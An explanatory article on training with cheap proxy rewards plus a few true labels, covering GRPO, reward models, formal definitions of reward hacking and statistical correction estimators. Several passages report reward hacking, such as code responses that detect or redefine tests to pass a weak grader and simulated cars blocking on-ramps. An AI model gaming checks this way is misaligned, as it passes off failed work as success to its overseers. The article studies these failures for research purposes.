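# Combining cheap proxy rewards with sparse true rewards during training

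## A cheap reward everywhere and a true reward on a few samples

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks, the true reward comes from a slow or expensive measurement, such as an expert's close reading of an answer or an attempt by a physical robot. Training can involve millions of outputs, too many to measure this way, so developers train on a cheaper reward that roughly tracks the true one.

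A proxy reward is a score that developers can easily compute for every output. On some outputs, it differs systematically from the true reward, which is the quantity that training should raise. A true label is one observation of the true reward or one human preference between two outputs. Researchers study how to combine many proxy scores with a few true labels to train a better system than either would alone.

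*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, is an early statement of the problem. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues proposed using the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often. In their framework, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance on all episodes counts. The episodes with a visible reward are either chosen at random or requested by the system, which picks the ones it would learn most from. The obvious baseline is to learn only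 from the episodes with a visible reward, which is slow. As a first experiment, they suggested a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

In that proposal the system has to discover its own proxies. The cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt, which is even easier to check, predicts it too. It must also learn when each proxy stops working. Visible dirt, for example, is no longer a good proxy once the mess is under the rug. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn et al., 2016) formalised a related problem, in which the reward can be computed in only a few labelled environments but the policy must also succeed in a wider set where it can't. Much of the later work starts from a proxy that the developers already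 have.

### The problem and three instances of it

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each output y in a situation x. For a chatbot, x is the prompt and y is the response. Suppose training produces N outputs, and the developers have a proxy reward for all of them but a true label for only n, where n is much smaller than N. They want the policy whose outputs, including those nobody will label, have the highest average true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) writes both rewards as functions of the same prompt and response, each with values between −1 and 1, and states the assumption behind ordinary practice that if the proxy is good, raising its average should also raise the average true reward.

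Here, "sparse" means that the true reward is measured for only a few outputs, though it may exist for all of them. The term "sparse reward" often has a different meaning. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) uses it for tasks in which few actions earn a high reward, or in which the reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. A game that gives a reward only for a win is sparse in that sense, even if the program receives the result of every game.

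A robot arm makes one attempt at a time, while its simulator can run many in parallel. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm with only four real episodes per policy update and drew the rest of their data from simulation. The simulator allows the same actions as the real arm, but an action can lead to a different next state, so the same policy earns a different total reward. The total in simulation is the proxy, and the total on the arm is the true reward. How accurately a source reproduces the target is usually called its fidelity, so the simulator is the low-fidelity source and the arm is the high-fidelity one.

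For a chatbot, human judgements cost far more than AI ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one judgement by a frontier AI model costs under a cent. A budget of $10,000 therefore buys more than a million AI judgements, or between 1,000 and 10,000 human ones. A developer might use an AI judge to score every response and an expert to score an occasional one.

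In programming, the proxy reward is a quick test and the true reward is a thorough one. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on programming problems with a weak check that a response could fool by defining its own test function, which the grader then executed. A response earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing this check. The strong check was the problem's real test suite. At the checkpoint where their runs started, 24.2% of the training responses were reward hacks, meaning that they passed the weak check but failed the strong one.

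### From rewards to changes in the policy

A robot collects a reward at every step, and training works with the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

For language models, developers commonly treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, so the return is just that reward.

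Policy gradient methods then adjust the policy's parameters θ to raise the average return J. In the single-response case the direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = average over sampled outputs of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The advantage A(x, y) is the reward of y minus a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average reward on that prompt. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces noise without changing the average gradient because, as Lambert explains, ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs.

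Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the return. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. In its standard form it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

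A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four responses to one programming problem show how the formula treats a wrong reward. The proxy tests accept A and B and reject C and D. Only A solves the problem, because B detects the tests and prints the expected answers.

| Response | Proxy reward | Advantage from proxy | True reward | Advantage from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +0.87 | 1 | +1.50 |
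| B, games the tests | 1 | +0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |

Under the proxy, training reinforces B as much as A. Correcting only B's reward changes all four advantages, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and some versions of GRPO leave it out.

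Many tasks have no test to run, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one. Developers turn such comparisons into a reward with a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single score r. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each one. The trained reward model can then score any response with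 little compute, and serves as the proxy. Its scores extrapolate from the true labels to responses that no person has compared.

A last piece of machinery, the KL penalty, keeps the policy from moving too far in pursuit of the reward. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy then maximises

average reward − β × average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

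where π_ref is a fixed reference policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

When r is a proxy, the exponential can greatly amplify its errors. Suppose the proxy overrates one kind of response by 0.5. The odds of that response against a correctly scored one are then about 1.6 times too high with β = 1, and about 148 times too high with β = 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces this error, but it also limits how far the policy can move towards responses that are actually better. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common as developers train models for reasoning with checkable answers, and many switch them off entirely. Li and colleagues used no KL term in one of their two environments.

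### Why a million biased scores can lose to a few hundred labels

Any estimate made from proxy scores has two kinds of error. Noise is the random part, which averages out as the scores accumulate. Bias is the systematic part, which stays the same size however many scores come in. For an average of N independent scores,

mean squared error = bias² + variance / N

where the variance is that of a single score. Suppose users would approve of 60% of a chatbot's answers, and an AI judge approves of 70% because it overrates long ones. The bias is 0.10. With a million judgements the variance term is about 0.0000002, the squared bias is 0.01, and the typical error is 0.10. Now ask 300 users, one answer each. Their verdicts have no bias in this example, the variance term is 0.24/300 = 0.0008, and the typical error is 0.028. In fact 24 user verdicts would already match the million judgements. A better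 judge is worth more: with a bias of 0.03 the million judgements equal about 270 true labels, and with a bias of 0.01 about 2,400.

Policy training relies more on comparisons between answers than on averages, so a judge's bias does harm when it favours some answers over others. If the judge added 0.10 to every answer's score, GRPO would remove the error by subtracting the group mean. But suppose users approve of 65% of short answers and 55% of long ones, while the judge approves of 65% of the short and 75% of the long. A million judgements, half on each kind, would put long answers ahead by 10 percentage points, with a standard error below 0.1 points. Four hundred user verdicts, split the same way, would put short answers ahead by about 10 points, with a standard error of 5 points, and would get the order right about 98% of the time. Another million judgements would only make the wrong order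 look more certain.

Real human labels are less clean than those assumed in this arithmetic. Lambert gives as a rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data "low-noise and high-bias". Human labels therefore still have some bias, and careless or poorly instructed raters can add more. The rule explains why the two sources might complement each other. More data would reduce the noise in human labels but costs too much, while the main weakness of AI labels is bias, which more data cannot fix.

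### What plays the part of the true reward in experiments

To test whether a method raises the true reward, researchers have to measure that reward far more often than the method is allowed to. Most experiments therefore use a stand-in for the true reward, which researchers can compute as often as they need and mostly hide from the training algorithm.

For chatbots, the usual stand-in for the true reward is a stronger reward model. Gao and colleagues established this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold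 model is generally much larger than the proxy to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can watch for overoptimisation, which is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

This set-up is easier than training with human raters in at least one respect. Gao and colleagues always label the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so their labels contain no random error. Human raters disagree with one another and with themselves, so a method that works with a few hundred gold labels may well need more labels from people.

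Code offers a more concrete stand-in for the true reward. Li and colleagues ran the strong check on every training response for reporting, but gave the training algorithm only a limited share of the results. They could therefore count exactly how many responses gamed the weak check at each step. Their analysis assumes that the strong check is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. However, a full test suite can still miss a bug, and a policy that learned to exploit the suite itself would look perfect in this kind of experiment.

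Robotics researchers often use an accurate simulator in place of the real world and a simplified simulator as the proxy. Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests this way, including one with a humanoid robot walking over rough terrain, and then repeated the approach on the physical arm. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, tested on Atari games and simulated highway driving. Their scarce signal was an occasional correction of a single action, which came from a simulated labeller in some experiments and a real person in others. Tests with physical robots and human labellers are much rarer than tests with simulated ones, but their results deserve more weight.

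### Three ways to use the proxy

Liu and colleagues sort the methods for combining simulators of different fidelity into three groups, and the sorting carries over to the other cases.

The simplest method is pooling, which puts the proxy data and the true data into one training set, perhaps with different weights. Replacing the proxy reward with the true one on checked outputs is also pooling, since the unchecked outputs keep their proxy scores. Pooling can achieve very little. In the chatbot example, adding 300 user verdicts to a million judge scores with a bias of 0.10, all weighted equally, reduces the bias of the combined average only to 0.09997. The best possible weighting would give the judge about 7% of the weight and reduce the typical error from 0.028 to 0.027, but the developer would need to know the size of the bias, which requires true labels to measure.

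Correction uses the true labels to learn the residual, which is the difference between the true reward and the proxy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a method for robots, assumes that the true reward is the sum of a prior reward, which the designers already have, and a residual that a neural network learns from human preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. The network takes the prior reward as one of its inputs, and the policy trains on the sum. In the simulator case, some methods instead penalise the simulated reward according to how far the simulator seems to depart from reality. Correction can remove far more bias than pooling, provided that the labelled outputs resemble the ones the policy later produces, because the network has to extrapolate to outputs unlike those it was trained on.

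The third way defines the objective using only the true data and uses the proxy to reduce noise. The proxy serves as a control variate, a correlated quantity whose known average makes it possible to reduce an estimate's variance without biasing it. If the proxy is badly biased, the estimate still targets the true reward, but the proxy reduces its noise less.

Pooling and correction both make the proxy part of what the policy maximises, so a policy trained either way gains reward by finding outputs that the proxy overrates, where the true data have not revealed the error. Jiang and colleagues train on the proxy reward and human corrections together. They argue that the two signals probably go wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other. Their experiments support this for the games and driving tasks they tried, but it can fail for other pairs of signals.

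Noise reduction avoids that risk in principle, but it needs fresh true data for every policy update because the true data alone determine the update's direction. The guarantee is also weaker in practice. Liu and colleagues accept some bias in their PPO version to keep the simulated and real data correlated, and they found that a badly estimated control variate coefficient can make the policy gradient noisier than it would be with the real data alone. Their algorithm therefore monitors its uncertainty and uses only the real data when the evidence for using the simulator is too weak.

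## Which proxy errors mislead a policy and which do not

Developers often judge a proxy by its average error on a sample of outputs with true labels. That average can be a poor guide to what the proxy will do in training. Suppose a policy can give four responses to a prompt, with true rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Before training it gives the worst response 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.627. Three proxies score the responses like this:

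| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Shifted proxy | Reversed proxy | Overpaying proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Poor | 33% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fair | 33% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Best | 33% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The shifted proxy is wrong by 0.5 on every response and does no harm, because a constant cancels out of the advantage.

The reversed proxy has a slightly larger average error, 0.54, and a policy that maximises it ends up giving only the worst response. But the true reward is 1 minus the proxy's score, so the proxy contains all the information in the true reward. Two true labels on different responses are enough to show whether the proxy is reversed, and a method that learns how the proxy relates to the true reward can then make full use of it.

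The overscoring proxy gives its highest score to the worst response, so a policy that fully maximises it does as badly as one trained on the reversed proxy. This happens even though the overscoring proxy is right on 99% of the policy's responses and its average error of 0.012 is far lower than that of the other two proxies.

### Correlation, ranking and the optimum

Other common measures of a proxy can also contradict one another:

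| Measure | Shifted | Reversed | Overpaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.012 |
| Correlation with the true reward under the starting policy | 1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Pairs of responses in the right order | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| True reward of the top-scoring response | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correlation under a reference policy shows whether, among the outputs that policy usually produces, those with higher true rewards tend to get higher proxy scores. It therefore depends on the policy as well as the proxy. If the starting policy gave all four responses equally often, the overscoring proxy's correlation would fall from 0.92 to −0.04, even though its scores would be the same.

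The standard test for reward models is agreement in ranking, the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. The result depends on which pairs the testers choose. The overpaying proxy gets three of the six possible pairs wrong, but it gets 97% right if the testers draw pairs of different responses from the starting policy, because that policy rarely produces the worst response.

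A proxy agrees with the true reward at the optimum if the output with the highest proxy score also has the highest true reward. Such a proxy can still rank the other outputs badly. For example, a proxy might score four responses, from worst to best, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 1. These scores put three of the six pairs in the wrong order, but a policy that maximises them gives the best response every time.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

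Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for a policy's average return. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. For example, suppose a robot earns a true reward of 1 for each room it cleans, and the rooms are an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but less true reward. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, it is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean.

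If the robot may also choose at random, even the two-room proxy is hackable. It scores cleaning the attic half the time, which has a true reward of 0.5, higher than always cleaning the kitchen, which has a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank every policy identically or one gives all policies the same value. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every single output correctly. Suppose a proxy gives the poor response above 0.5 instead of 0.3 and is otherwise right. It scores a policy that always gives the poor response (proxy 0.5, true 0.3) higher than one that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% (0.4 on both).

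By this standard, nearly every proxy in use is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", since it counts any badly ordered pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might rank washing dishes above solving climate change, but the robot is unlikely to face that choice during training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that the developers already have. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the base policy imitates human drivers. Optimising the proxy produced autonomous cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway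 traffic sped up but drivers on the ramps could wait indefinitely.

The over-rewarding proxy is hackable under both definitions. The proxy that gives the poor response 0.5 is hackable for Skalse and colleagues but not for Laidlaw and colleagues, because maximising it leads to the best response, which beats the base policy's average of 0.627. The reversed proxy is also hackable for Skalse and colleagues. For Laidlaw and colleagues it was never a correlated proxy, so maximising it is pursuing the wrong goal rather than hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to what developers worry about, but under it, whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the base policy. If a proxy leads to a response worth 0.6, that is hacking when the base policy averages 0.627 but an improvement when it averages 0.5.

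Correlation under the base policy does give some protection. If r is the correlation and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For single responses, it is the sum of π(y)²/π_base(y) over all responses, minus 1. Under the overpaying proxy, a policy that always gives the best response has a χ² of about 2, and the formula guarantees it a gain of at least 0.73 standard deviations (the real gain is 1.28). A policy that always gives the worst response has a χ² of 99. The formula then allows a loss of up to 2.25 standard deviations, and the real loss is 2.15. A well-correlated proxy can therefore do great harm only if the policy moves to outputs that the base policy rarely produced.

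Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, including the traffic simulation, an insulin controller and a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty took the true reward below that policy's. The chatbot's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.94 with a χ² penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, but the difference between the two was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The experimenters chose the best penalty strength by measuring the true reward, so a developer would need some true labels to match these results. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that their method still trains on one fixed proxy, and instead optimises for the worst case among all proxies with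 a given correlation to the true reward.

### When a wrong proxy still saves true labels

A proxy can be useful even when its optimum is wrong, if the developers have some true labels. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which having many proxy preferences provably reduces the number of expert preferences needed to train a policy. In their example, student doctors give many preferences between pieces of medical advice and an experienced doctor gives a few.

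The method has two stages. The first trains a policy on the students' preferences using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's encoder turns the patient's question into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into a probability for each possible answer. The second stage freezes both parts, inserts a small adapter between them and trains only the adapter on the expert's preferences. The adapter learns to translate what the student would say into what the expert would say. The method works under four conditions, in which "advice" means the whole probability distribution over answers.

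The student must give two patients the same advice exactly when the expert does. For example, both doctors should treat "I have a morning headache" and "I have a headache as I wake up" as the same case. If the student prescribes painkillers for every headache, but the expert orders a blood test for the morning ones, "painkillers" needs two translations. More expert labels won't help, because the adapter receives the same numbers for both kinds of patient. The example that Zhu and colleagues use comes close to failing this condition, because their student attributes a morning headache to stress and might well do the same for a headache at any other time.

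The student must give every kind of advice that the expert gives, though possibly to the wrong patients. A student who orders heart tests for the wrong patients meets this condition. If no student ever orders a brain scan, the decoder may never have learned to recommend one, and the adapter can only choose among recommendations the decoder can express.

A small number of dimensions, D, must be enough to describe the student's advice. This is plausible for medical questions, where sensible answers are a tiny part of all possible text. For a general chatbot, D could be so large that the saving disappears.

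Finally, when the student treats two patients almost alike, the expert must not treat them very differently. Suppose the student prescribes 50 mg to one patient and 52 mg to the other. If the expert prescribes 40 mg and 43 mg, the expert's doses differ by 1.5 times as much as the student's. If the expert prescribes 40 mg and 400 mg, they differ by 180 times as much. The adapter then has to learn a very steep function, which takes many more labels. Zhu and colleagues don't expect this condition to hold for crowd workers or for raters who deliberately mislead.

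In the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues replace the conditions on grouping and steepness with a single requirement that the distance between the expert's advice to any two patients be at most L times the distance between the student's. The student may now give different advice where the expert gives the same advice, such as for two phrasings of the same complaint. The translation still exists because different pieces of student advice can map to the same expert advice.

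The proxy has to get right which cases belong together, but these conditions don't require the student to be right about the treatments. A student who always swaps the treatments for two diseases can meet every condition, and a few expert labels would expose the swap.

The theorem's number of sufficient expert labels grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

(D/ε²) · (96 · L · √D / ε)^D

where ε is the permitted gap between the error on the labelled sample and the error in general, and L here also absorbs the steepness of the decoder. Without the proxy, D gives way to D′, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts, which Zhu and colleagues assume to be much larger. Since the dimension is in the exponent, the saving can be enormous. The absolute numbers are no use for planning, however: with D = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula already gives about 370 million labels.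 The comparison is also between two numbers that are sufficient, and the method without the proxy may need far fewer labels than its guarantee. The analysis further assumes that the first stage has learned the student's policy perfectly, and the 2024 version contains no experiments. Its practical value is as a guide to recruiting proxy raters, who should at least notice the differences that the expert would act on.

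### What a policy gradient does with a wrong reward

A proxy's effect also depends on the path that training takes. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) observed one part of this in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, where they trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target. In some runs the reward randomly counted failures as successes (false positives), and in others it counted successes as failures (false negatives). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose. They reasoned that a false positive encourages the robot to return to a state that doesn't solve the task, while a false negative does little damage as long as some other successful state still earns a reward.

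Part of the difference may arise because failures outnumber successes. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, a false-positive rate of 10% creates about ten false successes for each real one, while a false-negative rate of 10% removes only a tenth of the real ones. The flips were also random, so on average either kind of flip only narrows the gap between the rewards for success and failure, whereas a biased proxy would reward the same failure every time.

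Shang, Strauss and colleagues work out the dynamics more precisely in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyse a policy that has a single prompt and computes exact gradients. In the simplest case each output has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the output more probable. The logit of output y then changes at the rate

π(y) · A(y)

which is the output's current probability times its advantage under the proxy. They use this to sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones.

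An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average proxy reward at the start of training. Scoring the poor response above at 0 instead of 0.3 changes little, because both scores are below average and training makes the response rarer either way. The exception is an output that deserves the highest reward, because a low score would train the policy away from what it should learn.

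Errors on very improbable outputs are also benign if training is short enough. In the example of the proxy that overrates one response, that response starts with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.561, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.0056. The best response has a smaller advantage, 0.361, but it is much more probable, so its logit rises at 0.119, about 21 times as fast. Training therefore improves the policy at first. With exact gradients and unlimited time, the policy would still converge to the overrated response. The guarantee in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* therefore requires the output's starting probability to be exponentially smaller as training gets longer.

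The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm. If it scores above the policy's average and is much more probable than the best output, its logit rises faster than the best output's, and the policy can concentrate on the bad output and stall there for a long time.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five outputs, of which the best had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the other three had −1. In one run, the best output started with a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5. The policy's average true reward was therefore 0 at the start, and the mediocre output's logit initially rose at a rate of 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the best output. The policy moved to the mediocre output and stalled there. When the researchers gave the mediocre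 output a false reward of −1, only the best output had an above-average reward, and the policy moved directly to it. The delay under the true reward was shorter when the best output started at 0.10 or 0.15.

They prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The result depends on the two outputs having little in common. With a nearly correct proof and a correct one, for example, raising the probability of the first might also raise that of the second, and the policy may then need the reward for the nearly correct proof to reach the correct one.

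Partial credit is a proxy that can mislead a policy in some cases and help it in others. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO on prompts that each carried two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, so a proxy that gave 0.5 for each constraint over-rewarded responses that met only one. When the model was initially much better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. With the true reward, it learned both in roughly half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because fully correct responses were too rare at first. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. With some other pairs, partial credit succeeded where the true reward failed, so the model's initial success rate on each constraint is only a rough guide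 to which reward is better.

They also tested whether the classification helps developers choose a reward model. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. Their "harm-aware" accuracy is ordinary ranking accuracy, except that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. Accuracy was a much worse guide to which reward model would produce the best policy when the researchers measured it on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of on the training prompts.

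## Correcting the proxy's average with a small labelled sample

A few hundred true labels can correct a proxy's average score, even when they are too few to show which outputs the proxy scores wrongly. Suppose an AI grader scores 10,000 of a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, and its average is 0.70. Experts pick 200 of those answers at random and score them too. The experts' average is 0.60, while the grader's average on the same 200 answers is 0.72.

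The developers want to know what average score the experts would give all 10,000 answers. The grader's average of 0.70 has very little noise but an unknown bias. The experts' average of 0.60 has no bias, but it comes from only 200 answers. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.49, the standard error of their average is 0.49/√200, or about 0.035.

### The difference estimator

On the 200 answers that both scored, the grader was 0.12 too high on average. Subtracting 0.12 from its overall average gives 0.58. In general,

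estimate = average proxy on all N outputs + average of (true − proxy) on the n labelled outputs

Statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is unbiased however bad the proxy is, because it adds the proxy's average once and subtracts it once, and the two terms cancel in expectation.

This holds only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs and the developers did not train the proxy on the same labels. A grader trained on these 200 expert scores would look more accurate on them than it is on the other 9,800, so the correction would be too small. The developers can avoid this by splitting the labels, training the grader on one part and measuring its error on the other.

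The estimate's noise now comes mainly from the errors (true score minus proxy score) rather than the true scores. If the grader's and experts' scores both have a standard deviation of 0.49 and their correlation is 0.8, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.31, and the standard error falls from 0.035 to about 0.022.

### How much to trust the proxy

The same estimator can be written with an adjustable coefficient λ:

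estimate = average true label + λ · (average proxy on all N − average proxy on the n labelled)

Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator, and λ = 0 ignores the proxy. The grader scored the 200 checked answers 0.02 higher than the full set, so the random sample probably contained slightly better answers than usual. The experts' average is therefore probably a little too high as well, and λ sets how far to lower it. The grader's bias of 0.12 has no effect because it raises both proxy averages equally. A proxy used this way is called a control variate.

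When the n labelled outputs are part of the N, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n − (1/n − 1/N) · [2λ · Cov(true, proxy) − λ² · Var(proxy)]

where σ² is the variance of the true scores. The term in square brackets is largest, and the variance therefore smallest, at

λ* = Cov(true, proxy) / Var(proxy)

With this value, and with ρ for the correlation between the true and proxy scores, the variance becomes

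(1 − ρ²) · σ²/n + ρ² · σ²/N

If N is much larger than n, the second term is tiny, and the proxy multiplies the variance by about 1 − ρ². Because of the second term, even a perfect proxy can't reduce the variance below what true labels on all N outputs would give.

In the example, λ* is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.584. Its standard error is 0.021, about what 550 expert scores would give without the grader. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.67 from the experts' scores alone. An interval from the grader's scores alone would run from 0.69 to 0.71 and would almost certainly miss the true average.

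The next table shows how many labels alone would match 200 labels plus the proxy, assuming an unlimited number of proxy scores with the same standard deviation as the true scores.

| Correlation | Worth of 200 labels with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 2,051 |

With a weak proxy, the plain difference estimator is worse than ignoring the proxy. Using the best λ, which can be negative, avoids this. For example, the reversed proxy from the previous section has a correlation of −1 with the true reward, so λ* is −1 and the estimate is exactly the average true reward of all N outputs.

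Developers don't know λ* and have to estimate it from the same few labels. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) proves that with enough data the tuned estimate is never noisier than the labels alone. With few labels, the error in λ adds some noise. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, this error raises the main variance term by about 0.5% with 200 labels and 14% with ten. A developer with ten labels and a weak proxy may therefore do better without the proxy.

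### Labels that are not a simple random sample

Developers often send experts more of the answers that look suspicious, which can bias the correction. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are long, and the grader overrates long answers by 0.30 and short ones by 0.075, for an average of 0.12. If the experts check 100 of each, the average error on the checked answers is 0.19, and the difference estimator gives 0.51 instead of the correct 0.58. More labels in the same proportions would not fix this. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns more generally that the standard method requires that an output's chance of getting a label does not depend on what kind of output it is.

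Inverse-propensity weighting solves the problem by dividing each labelled error by the probability p that the output had of getting a label:

estimate = (1/N) · [sum of all proxy scores + sum over labelled outputs of (true − proxy)/p]

Each long answer had a 1 in 20 chance of being labelled, so each labelled one represents 20 long answers. Each labelled short answer represents 80 short answers. The weighted average error is (100 × 20 × 0.30 + 100 × 80 × 0.075)/10,000 = 0.12, which is the correct value.

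Dividing by small probabilities can make the estimate very noisy. If each output is independently chosen for labelling with probability p, an output with error e adds e² · (1 − p)/(p · N²) to the variance, where N is the number of outputs. Before dividing by N², an error of 1 adds 1 when p is one half and 999 when p is 1 in 1,000. In a pool of 10,000 answers, labelling one answer with an error of 1 and a p of 1 in 1,000 would move the estimate by 0.10. Small probabilities are safe only where the proxy is nearly right, and developers may not know where that is.

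Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, test using the proxy to choose which examples to label. They estimated Donald Trump's approval rating from a Pew survey, and labelled people more often when a predictor was unsure about them. With a good predictor, the typical error was 10% lower than with simple random sampling. When they distorted the predictor so that it put approval at 65% instead of the true 30%, the typical error was 86% higher than with simple random sampling. The distorted predictor made many wrong predictions with high confidence, so the people with the largest prediction errors were among the least likely to be labelled.

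They also found that a constant bias can add noise. If developers decide separately for each output whether to label it, the number of labels varies by chance, and each extra label adds another copy of the bias to the sum. In a simulation with a biased predictor, where every output was equally likely to be labelled, fixing the number of labels in advance cut the typical error by 30%.

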